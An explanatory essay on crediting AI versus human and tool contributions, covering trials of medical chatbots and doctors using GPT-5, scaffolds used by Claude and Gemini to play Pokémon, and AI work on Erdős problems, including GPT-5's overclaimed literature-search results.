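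*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, run between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined having the symptoms. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined these lists into an answer key.

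Three groups had to consult a chatbot at least once per scenario. One group's chatbot ran on GPT-4o, another's on Meta's Llama 3 and the third's on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked them the same questions.

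| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with one of these models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | about 47% | not significantly different |

On their own, the models averaged 94.9% for conditions and 56.3% for the course of action. The control group's 47% comes from a news report, heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, but it is consistent with the paper, which reports that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Together, the two figures imply about 33.5% for the chatbot users. The paper's abstract describes them as "no better than the control group" on both measures, which understates the difference on conditions, where they did significantly worse.

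Most of the control group looked things up, so the trial compares chatbots with people's usual sources rather than with their unaided judgment. Chatbot users scored about 13 points lower than the control group on identifying conditions, with no detectable difference on choosing a course of action.

The 60-point gap between the models and their users in identifying conditions probably overstates the problem somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the answer key, and there was no penalty for wrong guesses. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists more has more chances of a match. On the course of action, where people and models gave one answer each, the gap was about 12 points.

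### Where the right answers dropped out

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions each model had mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. Roughly 26 of the 60 points were therefore lost because the models mentioned relevant conditions less often in conversation than when tested alone. The other 34 were lost when users left relevant conditions out of their answers. These are net figures, since some users may have named a relevant condition that the model never mentioned.

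The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Users added symptoms later in 7 of the 16, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model's replies were likely to cover.

The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One user got part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. According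 to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), the user who got the right advice had written that the headache was the worst ever and came on suddenly.

Users then had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Two users explained their choices partly by how human the chatbot seemed, and one said it "seemed pretty confident". A few users handled the model well, steering it away from an error or withholding a symptom to test its suggestions.

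Public accounts of the trial put more of the blame on the models. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warned that asking a language model about symptoms could be dangerous because it could give wrong diagnoses and miss emergencies. Both happened, but the model had suggested most of the correct answers that were missing from users' final responses. Chatbot users judged urgency about as well as the control group, and all four groups tended to underestimate it.

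### A correct score for a different task

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they received a complete account of the case. It would be a mistake to credit that score to the team, for example by expecting patients with a chatbot to recognise their condition 95% of the time. A health service that bought a chatbot on this basis would greatly overestimate the benefit. Someone who saw only the users' results could make the opposite error and conclude that the models had little medical knowledge.

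The model's solo score also depends partly on human work that is easy to miss. Doctors wrote the case descriptions and included every symptom that mattered. They also included irrelevant details, so the models still had to find the important ones. A patient at home has no such description and has to think of mentioning a symptom like a stiff neck.

It is debatable who should have supplied the missing information. Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that models have the medical knowledge to ask good questions, but that training does not give them the goal of asking, because it rewards continuing and responding to the text they are given. If so, some of the loss Bean and colleagues found comes from a weakness in the models. Testing the models alone could not reveal this weakness, because they were given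 complete descriptions and had nothing to ask about.

Two tests without human participants also failed to predict how users would do. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and struggled with different scenarios than real people did.

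Solo tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, responded to a report that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, had underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That evaluation had made the chatbot choose one of four letters and had not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five newer models on 17 scenarios, in this exam style and with messages written as a patient might write them, and attributed the failures to the format. They tested the models alone, without real patients seeking help, so their result doesn't show how well users would do with them.

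### Trials with other users and newer models

A model's advice may not improve people's decisions even when the model has the full case. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 600 people in Germany. Participants read a case based on a real patient's own description and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating themselves. They then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. The researchers had entered the case into both tools themselves. Accuracy stayed about the same with ChatGPT's advice (54.8% before, 54.2% after) but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's.

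Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) alone, so its users got most of the available benefit. Less benefit may have been available from ChatGPT. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviews earlier studies in which language models got 58–76% of such decisions right and laypeople 47–62%. In separate interviews by Kopka and colleagues, interviewees complained about generic replies and about having too much information to weigh up.

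Doctors have gained more from AI, at least on difficult cases. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could give up to three diagnoses for each complex written case. Participants without AI included the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

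The doctors in the AI group answered each case before seeing the AI's suggestions, and 25.4% of these first answers were right. After they saw the suggestions, their accuracy was 32 percentage points higher than that, and 20 points higher than the accuracy of the separate group without AI. The comparison between randomised groups is more trustworthy, because doctors who know that help is coming may put less effort into a first answer.

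These doctors rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis after an incorrect suggestion from GPT-5; only 1 of 69 correct answers became wrong this way. They lost accuracy through caution, switching to the right diagnosis in only 85 of the 178 cases where they were wrong and GPT-5 was right. As with Bean's participants, about half of the useful suggestions went unused, even though these users were experts with a much stronger model.

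Bentegeac and colleagues compare their findings with other trials in which doctors diagnosed written cases. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors with a language model scored 2 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference within the margin of error, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than both groups. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested two ways for doctors to work with an AI. Doctors scored 85% and 82% with these and 75% with conventional resources, while the AI alone scored 90%.

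In one trial, users scored higher with the model than the model did alone. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave three cases to 68 medical students in Germany. Half could use any source except a language model. The others made a diagnosis in the same way, then consulted GPT-4o and answered again. They had to use a standard prompt and enter the complete case, starting over if they left anything out.

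| Trial | People without the AI | People with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, naming a condition | about 47% | at most 34.5% | 94.9% |
| Kopka and colleagues, Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% | 70% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Roemer and colleagues | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |

The students who used GPT-4o beat both the other students and the model alone. The synergy of 6 points comes from only 6 answers out of 102, however, and depends almost entirely on one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. GPT-4o usually suggested a form of arthritis that begins in childhood. It ranked the right diagnosis first in only 6 of 34 sessions on this case, but in 67 of 68 on the other two. The students who used it gave 18 right answers on the arthritis case, 12 more than the model, and 61 on the other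 two, 6 fewer than the model.

Even on the arthritis case, the model did some harm. Of the 34 students, 25 had the right diagnosis before consulting it and 18 had it afterwards. Two students kept the right diagnosis after asking the model about the age limit for the childhood disease. If all 34 had kept their own answer on this case and taken the model's on the other two, they would have got 92 of 102 right, or 90%. A result like that makes collaboration worthwhile, but it requires people to know when to use the model's answer instead of their own.

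Roemer's trial shows that people working with a model can outperform the model alone, even when the model is better than they are overall, and that making sure the model gets complete input probably helps. The trial had only three cases and 34 students using the model, so it can't show how often this happens. Students with GPT-4o also took longer, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the others.

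A much larger trial could help separate these explanations. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a trial in which 6,360 laypeople each judged one of 48 cases unaided, then answered again after using either the Chinese language model DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 doctors on the same cases. The comparison between DeepSeek and search could be biased because the researchers excluded DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes but search users only if they finished in under three. This may have removed more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group.

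### The baseline and the headline

In the kidney trial, doctors who used AI scored 20 points higher than doctors without it and 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone. A journalist could accurately report this as a large improvement from giving doctors AI or as a large drop from GPT-5's score when doctors were involved.

The same choice of comparison affects the average across many studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the preprint of the meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone and 0.23 lower than the better of the person or AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that many studies focus on the comparison with people alone, which makes the teams look better.

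The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge needs to know whether AI helps the doctor, while one that could let the AI decide some cases needs to compare the doctor-AI team with the AI alone. The AI alone was not a real alternative for Bean's participants, because someone at home still has to describe the symptoms. Their most relevant baseline was the control group, which could search the internet.

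The kind of task mattered too. Teams scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better solo performer when people had to choose among fixed options, and 0.19 above when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 results and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer and the person picked one. Only three of the experiments gave each a fixed part of the work in advance.

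Who was better alone made a larger difference. Teams beat both solo scores by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger party, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues give examples from one set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
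| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. But part of the pattern follows from the definition of synergy. If people ignored the AI completely, synergy would be zero for the birds and −18 points for the reviews. Reluctance to take the AI's advice therefore lowers synergy more when the AI is better, as it was in most of the medical trials.

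Showing people how confident the AI was and explaining its answer are both popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference in the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis included only experiments that reported how people and the AI each scored alone, so its averages leave out tasks that neither can do alone, where collaboration might matter most.

### Two abilities in one person

Averages also hide differences between users. Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory in their multiple-choice study to separate people's solo ability from their skill at working with AI. Test designers use this method to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time.

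Each person gets two ability scores, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI, and each question *j* gets a difficulty *d*. In simplified form, with σ the same sigmoid function that reward models use:

P(right alone) = σ(θ − *d*)

P(right with AI) = σ(κ − *d*)

On a question of difficulty 0, someone with θ = 0 and κ = 1 has a 50% chance of answering correctly alone and a 73% chance with AI. Because the formula includes difficulty, people who happened to get easy questions while using AI don't look like skilled collaborators just because their questions were easy.

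Riedl and Weidmann fitted this model to 11,008 answers to 396 questions. It predicted held-out answers clearly better than a version that gave each person a single ability. Across all participants, θ and κ correlated at only 0.34, compared with 0.64 among those who had answered six questions alone instead of three. Three questions give little information about any one person, so the method describes how abilities vary across a population but cannot reliably identify the best collaborators.

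People's ability varied less with AI than without it. The variance fell from 1.39 to 0.58, which the paper describes as narrowing the skill gap by 59%. The reduction is about 35% in standard deviations, which are closer to what most people mean by a gap. Skill at doing the task alone mattered about half as much once people had AI. Skill at collaborating with the AI mattered more on questions that it tended to get right, so a better model may make this skill more important.

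On questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone, teams did 4.6 percentage points better than they would have by always deferring to whichever was more accurate on that question, so some teams did more than choose well between two answers.

Riedl and Weidmann studied what good collaborators do by using language models to rate how far each user's prompts took account of what the AI knew and could do. Users with higher ratings did better with AI, but there was no clear evidence that they did better alone. When a user's prompts scored higher than usual for that user, the AI's replies were also better. This would fit the medical trial, where a patient who realised that the model could not know how fast the headache came on would be more likely to mention it. But the ratings were based on the prompts, so they may reflect how well the prompts were written rather than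 what the user was thinking. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for length, spelling and readability, but do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

If working with AI is a separate skill, training might improve it. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors who had taken a course in using AI scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% for the control group. The gain is among the largest in these trials, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the course from that of the model. That would require another group of doctors who used the same model without taking the course.

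## Pokémon: how much of the play belonged to the tools around the model

In the medical trials, people worked with a model directly. When a model plays a long video game, the human help is harder to see because most of it is in the tools, prompts, memory and code that people build around the model. Together these form the scaffold, which developers often call a harness. Viewers who overlook the scaffold may credit the model with everything that happens on screen.

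The best-known example is Pokémon, a series of Nintendo games that began in 1996. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, wins badges from eight gym leaders and then battles to become champion. A person needs about 25 hours to finish a game.

### Why a children's game became a test

The Information reports that David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, wanted to see how the company's model Claude would handle a long project alone. Few individual moves in Pokémon are difficult, but the player has to pursue goals over thousands of them, and anyone can follow the player's progress. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) reported that Claude 3.0 Sonnet had never left the house where the game begins, while the new Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges. A public stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red drew a large audience.

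On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to the game Claude was playing. Gemini became champion on 2 May, after 813 hours. Claude had not finished, so viewers wondered whether Gemini was the better player.

### What the scaffolds supplied

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, says in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model's first difficulty is working out what the pixels mean. Both developers built their scaffolds partly to compensate for that weakness.

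Anthropic said Claude had basic memory, the pixels on the screen, and functions for pressing buttons and navigating. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* adds that Hershey put an overlay on the screen and let Claude read data from the game's memory, so that misreading the picture would confuse it less. Qingze Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) pieces together further details from public sources. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes Zhang's scaffold in an appendix.

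| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Screenshot with an overlay, plus data from the game's memory | Screenshot with an overlay, plus data from the game's memory as text |
| Finding the way | A navigation function | A map that filled in as Gemini explored, and a route-planning helper |
| Remembering | A knowledge base that Claude maintained | Summaries every 100 turns, condensed every 1,000, and a list of goals |
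| Criticism | A second copy of Claude that helped maintain the knowledge base | A second copy of Gemini that reviewed the play every 25 turns |
| Puzzles | None reported | A helper for boulder puzzles |

Gemini's map labelled each explored square by type, such as water, grass or ground, counted visits to it, and marked the doors to other areas. Gemini could make little use of the raw picture. It played about as well during the part of the run when Zhang removed the images, so its victory is almost no evidence that it could see the game.

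The route-planning and puzzle helpers were copies of Gemini with specialised prompts. The route planner was prompted to simulate a path-finding method mentally, without being told which one, and it found routes of up to 150 actions. Gemini did this work itself, although the scaffold supplied the map.

Zhang changed the scaffold during the first run when Gemini had trouble. He told viewers that he gave no walkthroughs. The closest he came was telling Gemini to speak twice to a particular character to get a key, a requirement he considered a bug in the game. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him asking people not to treat the stream as a benchmark, because the two models had different tools and received different information. He also pointed out that Claude's scaffold had gone through similar refinements before its stream began, which meant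 that viewers did not see most of the help Claude received.

Gemini began a second run on 22 May with a scaffold that stayed fixed throughout, and finished in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first run. We can't credit the whole improvement to the better scaffold, because Zhang also used a newer version of the model and told it in a new prompt to ignore what it knew about the game. Google's report calls this run "fully autonomous". Nobody steered it while it was under way, but the scaffold already contained what Zhang had learned from watching the first run.

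### The boulders in Victory Road

In Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, the player pushes boulders onto switches to open the way. In the first run, Gemini solved two of the cave's four boulder puzzles without a special tool, then made slow progress on the other two, so Zhang added the boulder helper.

| Part of the solution | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A text description of the cave | Scaffold |
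| Noticing that Gemini was struggling and deciding to add a helper | Zhang |
| A prompt explaining how boulders move and how to check a route | Scaffold, though Gemini wrote most of the text of the helpers' prompts |
| The sequence of moves | Gemini, acting as the helper |
| Turning the moves into button presses | Scaffold |

A copy of the same model could help because Gemini tended to repeat old actions once its record of the game grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. One of the Victory Road puzzles also has a misleading layout, since the player must push a boulder all the way across the cave and ignore nearer boulders, ladders and exits. Gemini did better on such puzzles when it had to plan the whole route at once, from a shorter record. The helper worked this way and solved some of the puzzles on its first try.

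Gemini therefore had the ability to find the moves, and Zhang found a way to bring it out. How much difference he made is unknown, because Gemini had already solved two puzzles and might have solved the others in another day or another month. The second run doesn't resolve this, because it had the helper from the start. The model also mattered. With the same scaffold, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash could not find similarly long routes and often missed simpler ones.

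The scaffold also caused a problem that Gemini solved on its own. It limited how quickly Gemini could press buttons, and on a sloping road Gemini got stuck on a square that a player can leave only by pressing buttons faster. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini escaped by using a move that flies the player to another town. The trap cannot occur in the ordinary game, so no published guide could have contained the answer. The escape is therefore better evidence of Gemini's own problem-solving than its final victory is.

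### What a fair comparison needs

To compare two models, a researcher should finalize the scaffold, run both models on it, and log anything a person does after the runs begin. To measure what the scaffold contributes, the researcher should remove one component at a time and compare the results. A playthrough lasting hundreds of hours is hard to repeat, so most experiments of this kind use part of a game or a different task.

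*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) ran every model on the same scaffold, OpenCode, and measured how fast each one played. In one test, models tried to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue, choosing their actions from the current screen. The last column converts frames to time at the Game Boy's roughly 60 frames a second.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Approximate game time |
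|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

A fourth model, Kimi K3, stalled early in the game. Since the scaffold was the same, the gaps come either from the models or from how well the scaffold suited each one. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that this fit can matter. On workspace tasks, Gemini scored 68.41 with a scaffold that an automated process had refined using Claude Opus, compared with 73.89 with the plain scaffold the process had started from. A careful comparison would therefore also test each model with a scaffold tuned for it.

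A component's presence is weak evidence that it matters. *Research Notes*, a post about running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, reports that Claude hardly ever used the navigation tool after the author turned it on. Removing components gives better evidence of their importance. *PokéAI* (2025) did this for a program that uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to fight Pokémon battles. Outside games, *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) and *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) did the same for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The second paper's system is called E-Ledger.

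| System and measure | Complete system | Component removed | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PokéAI*, battles won | 80.8% | Option to flee | 79.6% |
| | | Option to switch Pokémon | 58.8% |
| *Living-Harness*, average score | 83.09 | Rules for updating memory and workflow | 73.38 |
| | | Memory of past episodes | 77.34 |
| | | Map of the workflow | 79.50 |
| E-Ledger, tasks completed safely | 75% | Store of hidden rules | 40% |
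| | | Record of the current state | 65% |
| | | Approval check on actions | 70% |

The option to flee helped little, partly because DeepSeek-V3 sometimes ran from battles it could have won. The game offers fleeing and switching to every player, so the Pokémon figures measure the value of those moves more than help from a developer. The E-Ledger figures come closer to measuring that help. Without its store of hidden rules, the agent had no information about side effects that its tools failed to report, and safe completions fell by almost half. Without the approval check, the agent still completed 80% of tasks but broke more rules.

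These losses need not add up to the scaffold's total contribution, because components can overlap or depend on each other, as the contributions of a person and a model can. None of these experiments covers a whole playthrough, so they cannot measure the scaffold's share of Gemini's victory.

### The case for testing with tools

People use tools too. Many children finished Pokémon with a printed guide and a friend's advice, and few people would test an accountant without a spreadsheet. A model that can't make out a tree on a 1990s screen may still be good at planning, and a researcher can test its planning by describing the tree in words.

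Testing a model without tools can also badly understate what it can do. Hu notes that the best model scored 0.48% on VideoGameBench, which provides only screenshots and buttons. Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished a long game when given text and a map, so the low score did not show that language models were incapable of finishing one.

*Self-Harness* (2026) provides more systematic evidence. Three models stayed unchanged while each proposed edits to its own scaffold after studying records of its attempts. An automatic test determined which edits were kept. Pass rates rose for all three models on all three benchmarks, so the original scores had understated what each model could do. The models also deserve some credit for the better scaffolds, because they wrote the edits.

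Models differ in how much they gain from the same tool. In its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that letting the model keep notes in files improved its play in the card game Slay the Spire three times more than it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Keeping useful notes is a real ability that a test without notes would not measure. It is much like the skill at working with AI that Riedl and Weidmann measured in people.

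But help can also make results worse. On one level in SpeedrunBench, Fujinuma and colleagues asked models to write a complete list of moves and improve it over repeated attempts, starting either from nothing or from another model's slow but successful run. Five of the six models that tried both finished the level 3.8 to 4.9 times faster when they started from nothing. Given the slow run, they made only small changes to it. The sixth, GLM 5.2, reached the goal only when it had the run to copy.

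The case for tools is strongest for general ones, such as notes, that a model would also have in ordinary work. It is weaker for the boulder helper, which existed because someone had watched the model struggle in that particular cave. A company giving a model a new task will not have watched it attempt that task for hundreds of hours, so Gemini's first two boulder puzzles are a better guide for that company than the last two.

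### Lighter scaffolds in 2026

According to Hu, by the time Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, the developers had removed the critic and many hints about reading the screen from Claude's scaffold, but had added tools for zooming in and for saving parts of screenshots. The scaffold changed more with Fable 5, which Anthropic reported had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. Anthropic did not publish the scaffold, the cost or the number of attempts.

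Hu therefore built a minimal scaffold of about 800 lines of code and let Fable 5 play a Chinese translation of FireRed. The model saw only the current screenshot, its own notes and summaries of earlier play, and could only press buttons and rewrite the notes. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. This was a single run that covered one badge of eight, but Hu published the code, the log and every frame, so others can check for hidden help.

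The log shows that Fable 5 wrote a note to collect an item called Oak's Parcel. It wrote this 141 turns before the game first gave it the item, although the prompt had told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. Fans have documented FireRed in great detail, and the model had evidently learned much of the plot in training. Some credit for its progress therefore belongs to those fans, and no change to the scaffold can remove their contribution.

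Hu also tried the same setup on Pokémon Crystal, which takes place in a different region. In 763 turns and three attempts, Fable 5 never got past the first road. Hu attributes the difference to the model's more detailed memory of FireRed. That is plausible, but the games' maps also differ, and the Crystal test ended when the money ran out. A version of FireRed with a rearranged map would be a better test, and Hu plans to try an unfamiliar map next.

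Memory can mislead a model too. Gemini spent many hours in Pokémon Blue looking for Tea, a drink that a guard wants in the remake but that does not exist in the original.

In May 2025 it was too soon to say that Gemini 2.5 Pro could finish Pokémon by itself, because it needed the game's data as text and Zhang had repeatedly changed its tools during the run. Fable 5's success a year later does not make that claim true, because Fable 5 is a different model. A prediction that language models would soon manage without such tools was early but proved right, at least for a game they had read about. Gemini already deserved credit for planning long routes, since it planned them itself once it had a map it could read.

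## Erdős problems: separating AI proofs from literature searches and human work

Fable 5's head start in FireRed came from fans who had documented the game. In mathematics, a model may get similar help from a proof published decades ago, either in its training data or through a web search. This help is harder to spot, because often only a specialist can tell the old proof from a new one.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed over a thousand problems, scattered across many sources. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website that collects these problems and marks each one as open or solved. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked as open.

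### Ten problems in October 2025

That autumn, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search the mathematical literature for the problems Bloom listed as open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that it found published solutions to ten of them, published partial results on ten others, and a misprint in the wording of one more.

Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, then wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" problems and had advanced eleven others. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder. Bloom called it "a dramatic misinterpretation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts, including Weil's.

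The mistake was easy to make because "open" and "found" are both ambiguous. Bloom marked a problem as open when he did not personally know of a solution. Sawhney and Sellke define the label slightly differently, as meaning that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Under either definition, someone may already have solved an "open" problem. "Found" can mean either worked out or looked up. It was therefore true that GPT-5 had found solutions to problems listed as open, but the claim that those problems were "previously unsolved" was unambiguously false.

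The announcement gave GPT-5 credit that belonged to the mathematicians who had published the solutions. This made the model seem better at proving theorems than it was and drew attention away from its ability to search the literature.

The literature search was difficult and useful. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently written without realising that it resolved an Erdős problem. In 1947, Marshall Hall published a counterexample that settles problem 707, decades before Erdős posed the question. Searching for the problem's name would not find either result. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought at the time that saving people this kind of tedious work was AI's most immediate use in mathematics.

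### Problem 728, step by step

Within three months, AI systems were producing new proofs. Problem 728 was the first that mathematicians generally accepted as solved by an AI system alone. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, records who did what.

The problem concerns factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Suppose a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly. How large can the gap, a + b − n, be? For example, if n = 6, a = 5 and b = 3, the gap is 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 does divide 6! × 2! = 1,440. The new theorem is that for infinitely many n the gap can be close to any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n, even when a and b both stay well below n.

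The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The question then becomes whether C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. Ernst Kummer proved that a prime p divides C(2m, m) exactly once for each carry when you add m to itself in base p. In base 2, for instance, 3 is 11, and adding 11 to 11 takes two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 twice.

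A value of m can fail because some small prime produces too few carries, or because an unusually high power of that prime divides one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k. The proof counts the failures between M and 2M and shows that, when M is large, there are fewer failures than values in the range, so at least one m works.

On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, announced a proof of an Erdős problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and Harmonic's Aristotle system had translated it into Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. But the website's wording of the problem was vague, and participants in its forum concluded that the proof covered only one reading. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the version the forum had settled on. The response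 was that it would, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Posing the problem | Erdős and three co-authors, in 1975 |
| Deciding which version they meant | Participants in the website's forum |
| Asking for a proof, then for a stronger one | Barreto |
| Argument in prose | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Formal proof | Aristotle |
| Checking the formal proof | Lean |
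| Simplifying the formal proof | Aristotle, run again by Boris Alexeev |
| Looking for earlier solutions | A forum user called KoishiChan, who found none |
| Readable account | Sothanaphan and ChatGPT, which drafted much of the text |

Some people at first believed that the second proof relied on a human's mathematical observation, which would have made it joint work. Barreto said nobody had supplied one, and Tao vouched for the AI systems' autonomy.

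Still, without the forum, Barreto would not have known which version of the problem to ask GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to solve. The result is therefore good evidence of what the two systems could do once somebody had given them a precise problem. It gives no reason to think they would have noticed that their first proof might address the wrong version.

Earlier mathematicians also deserve credit. Sothanaphan notes that the strategy resembles work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. When forum participants asked Pomerance about the proof, he said he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own earlier argument, and he soon did. So the proof was new, as far as anyone knows, but an expert in the area could have produced it fairly quickly.

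### From 700 answers to four

One success does not show how often the same systems fail. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) published their failures as well as their successes, partly on Tao's advice. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that Bloom then listed as open. Aletheia writes a solution, checks it in ordinary language and revises it, or gives up. Human mathematicians then examined the answers that passed its check.

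| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős intended | 13 |
| New solutions, complete or partial | 4 |

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose, and many of those were trivial. Sometimes the website contained a mistake, and occasionally Erdős's own paper did. More often, Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term because nobody had given it the site's definitions. A formal proof would not have exposed these errors, since a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it is given.

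Nine of the remaining 13 problems already had published solutions. Aletheia had found five of these in the literature, as GPT-5 had done in October. Aletheia seems to have solved the other four independently, and people found the earlier solutions only afterwards. That left two complete solutions (problems 652 and 1051) and two partial ones (654 and 1040).

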